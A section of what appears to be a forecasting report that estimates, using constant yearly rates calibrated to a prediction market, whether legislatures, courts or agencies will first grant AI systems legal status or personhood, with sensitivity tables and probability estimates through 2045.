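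The simplest way to estimate whether legislatures, courts or agencies will be first to give AI a legal status is to assign each a yearly rate of doing so. Call these rates L, C and A, and their sum S. If the rates stay constant, the chance that none of the three has acted after T years is e^(−S×T), where e is about 2.718. The formula compounds the chance of no action over any length of time. For example, if the chance of action is 5% each year, the chance of no action for two years is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

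Whenever the first act comes, the chance that a legislature is responsible is its share of the total rate, L/S. The chance that a legislature is first within T years is therefore:

(L/S) × (1 − e^(−S×T))

The annual rate S can be estimated from Manifold's price on 9 May 2026, which implied a 22% chance of AI personhood in any country by the end of 2030. The chance of no AI personhood over those 4.65 years is therefore 78%, so e^(−S×4.65) = 0.78. Since ln 0.78 is −0.248, S is 0.248/4.65, or about 0.053 a year. If that rate continued, the chance of AI personhood somewhere would reach 40% by the end of 2035 and 65% by the end of 2045.

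No prediction market splits S by institution, so the shares have to be judgements. A reasonable starting point is 65% for legislatures, 30% for courts and 5% for agencies.

Legislatures get the largest share because personhood binds creditors and other third parties, and judges in AI cases have repeatedly told people to ask lawmakers. Courts get a substantial share because judges have let idols own property and were about as quick as parliaments to recognise rivers as legal persons. The agencies' 5% mostly covers mistakes. For example, a registry might list an AI system as an owner, and a court might later uphold the entry.

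The next table keeps S at 0.053 and changes only the shares.

| Judgement | Shares (legislature / court / agency) | Legislature first by end of 2030 | Court first | Agency first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 65 / 30 / 5 | 14.3% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Judges keep deferring to lawmakers | 80 / 15 / 5 | 17.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Judges become bolder | 45 / 50 / 5 | 9.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Registries are careless | 50 / 25 / 25 | 11.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

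In every row, there is a 78% chance that no institution gives AI a legal status by the end of 2030. A court is more likely than a legislature to be first only in the third row, which requires judges to act differently than they have so far.

How a court ruling is defined could matter as much as how judges behave. A higher court may well overturn a first ruling, as one did in the Australian DABUS case, but the first ruling would still count in Manifold's court market. Suppose twice as many rulings would count if they did not have to be final. C then doubles from 0.016 to 0.032, L and A stay the same, and S rises to about 0.069.

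With a more active court, the chance that someone has acted by the end of 2030 rises from 22% to 28%. The chance that a court is first almost doubles, from 6.6% to 12.7%, while the chance that a legislature is first hardly changes, falling from 14.3% to 13.8%. Both institutions are unlikely to act within a few years, so the court would rarely act before a legislature that would otherwise have been first. This is more likely over a longer period, and by the end of 2045 the same change lowers the legislature's chance of being first from 42% to 37%.

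The estimate simplifies by treating the rates as constant and independent. Strong evidence that an AI system was conscious would encourage both judges and legislators. If it doubled all three rates, the first recognition would come sooner, but each institution's chance of being first would stay the same. Exclusion laws, however, mainly restrain courts, so if they spread far beyond the four American states that have them, the courts' chance would fall below 30%.

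### Is the market's rate too high?

Experience so far doesn't show whether 5.3% a year is right. No AI system has gained an enforceable right or duty of its own in the nearly ten years since the European Parliament's vote. The chance of such a long wait would be 59% at a rate of 5.3% a year and 91% at 1%, which favours the lower rate by only about three to two.

The market and the legislation now under discussion give better reasons for a lower estimate. Part of the market's 22% probably reflects symbolic gestures or AI-run companies that a careless reader could count as personhood, and part is the usual overpricing of unlikely events in thinly traded markets. Neither Argentina's bill nor Delaware's draft would make an AI system itself a person. Even the fastest river laws took one or two years from the first serious demand, so a legislature would have to start fairly soon to act by the end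 of 2030.

There are two reasons not to set the estimate too low. The criterion requires only one enforceable capacity, in any one of hundreds of countries, states or provinces. AI is also improving quickly, so arguments about systems "more capable than today's" may soon apply to systems that people use.

A rate of 1% a year until the end of 2030 seems about right, rising to 2% a year in 2031–35 and 3% a year in 2036–45. The increase allows for more capable AI systems, more people who believe these systems are conscious, and more money under the systems' control. Compounded from December 2026, these rates give a cumulative probability of 4% by the end of 2030, 13% by 2035 and 36% by 2045.

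### Estimates for the outcomes still open

Idaho's legislature was the first institution to deny AI personhood, so that outcome needs no forecast. The figures below for the other outcomes are this report's own estimates, not published forecasts. Each is the chance that the event will have happened somewhere in the world.

| Outcome | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 | Likely to be first |
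|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional status in a role other than driver or inventor | 50% | 80% | 95% | Agency or legislature, about equally |
| Company shell run by AI | 50% | 75% | 90% | Legislature (90%) |
| Personhood of the AI system itself | 4% | 13% | 36% | Legislature (65%) |

An American agency and Michigan's legislature both treated software as a car's driver in 2016, so functional status in general may already be settled. The row therefore covers a new role, such as acting as a lawyer's agent.

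Its figures come from a simple count. Officials and legislators have placed AI in two such roles in almost eleven years, as a driver from 2016 and as an inventor on a South African patent in 2021. That is a rate of about 0.19 a year, which would give 53%, 81% and 97%. The table rounds these down because starting the count at the first event slightly overstates the rate. Courts have perhaps a one in ten chance of being first here, because they have preferred to call AI a tool.

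The 50% estimate for a company shell starts from three guesses about what will happen by the end of 2030. Delaware might pass a law that lets an AI agent manage a company (40%), Argentina might pass its bill in a form that requires no human manager (10%), and some other jurisdiction might do something similar first or instead (20%). If these were independent, the chance that none would happen would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%, and the chance of at least one would be 57%. The estimate is lowered to about 50% because they are not independent, since one scandal involving an AI-run company could frighten legislators everywhere.

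At a steady rate, that 50% would rise to 79% by 2035 and 96% by 2045. The table's figures are lower because another four years without such a law would be a sign that legislators keep putting humans back in charge, as Wyoming's did. Exclusion laws should make little difference because they do not directly address AI-run companies. The remaining 10% is mostly the chance that a registrar expressly accepts an AI manager under an existing statute.

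The estimate for personhood is the least certain of the three. Doubling every yearly rate would raise the figures to 8%, 25% and 59%, and halving every rate would lower them to 2%, 7% and 20%. Splitting the 36% for 2045 in proportion to the starting shares gives a 23% chance that a legislature will have been first to make an AI system a legal person, 11% for a court and 2% for an agency. That leaves a 64% chance that nobody will have done it by then.
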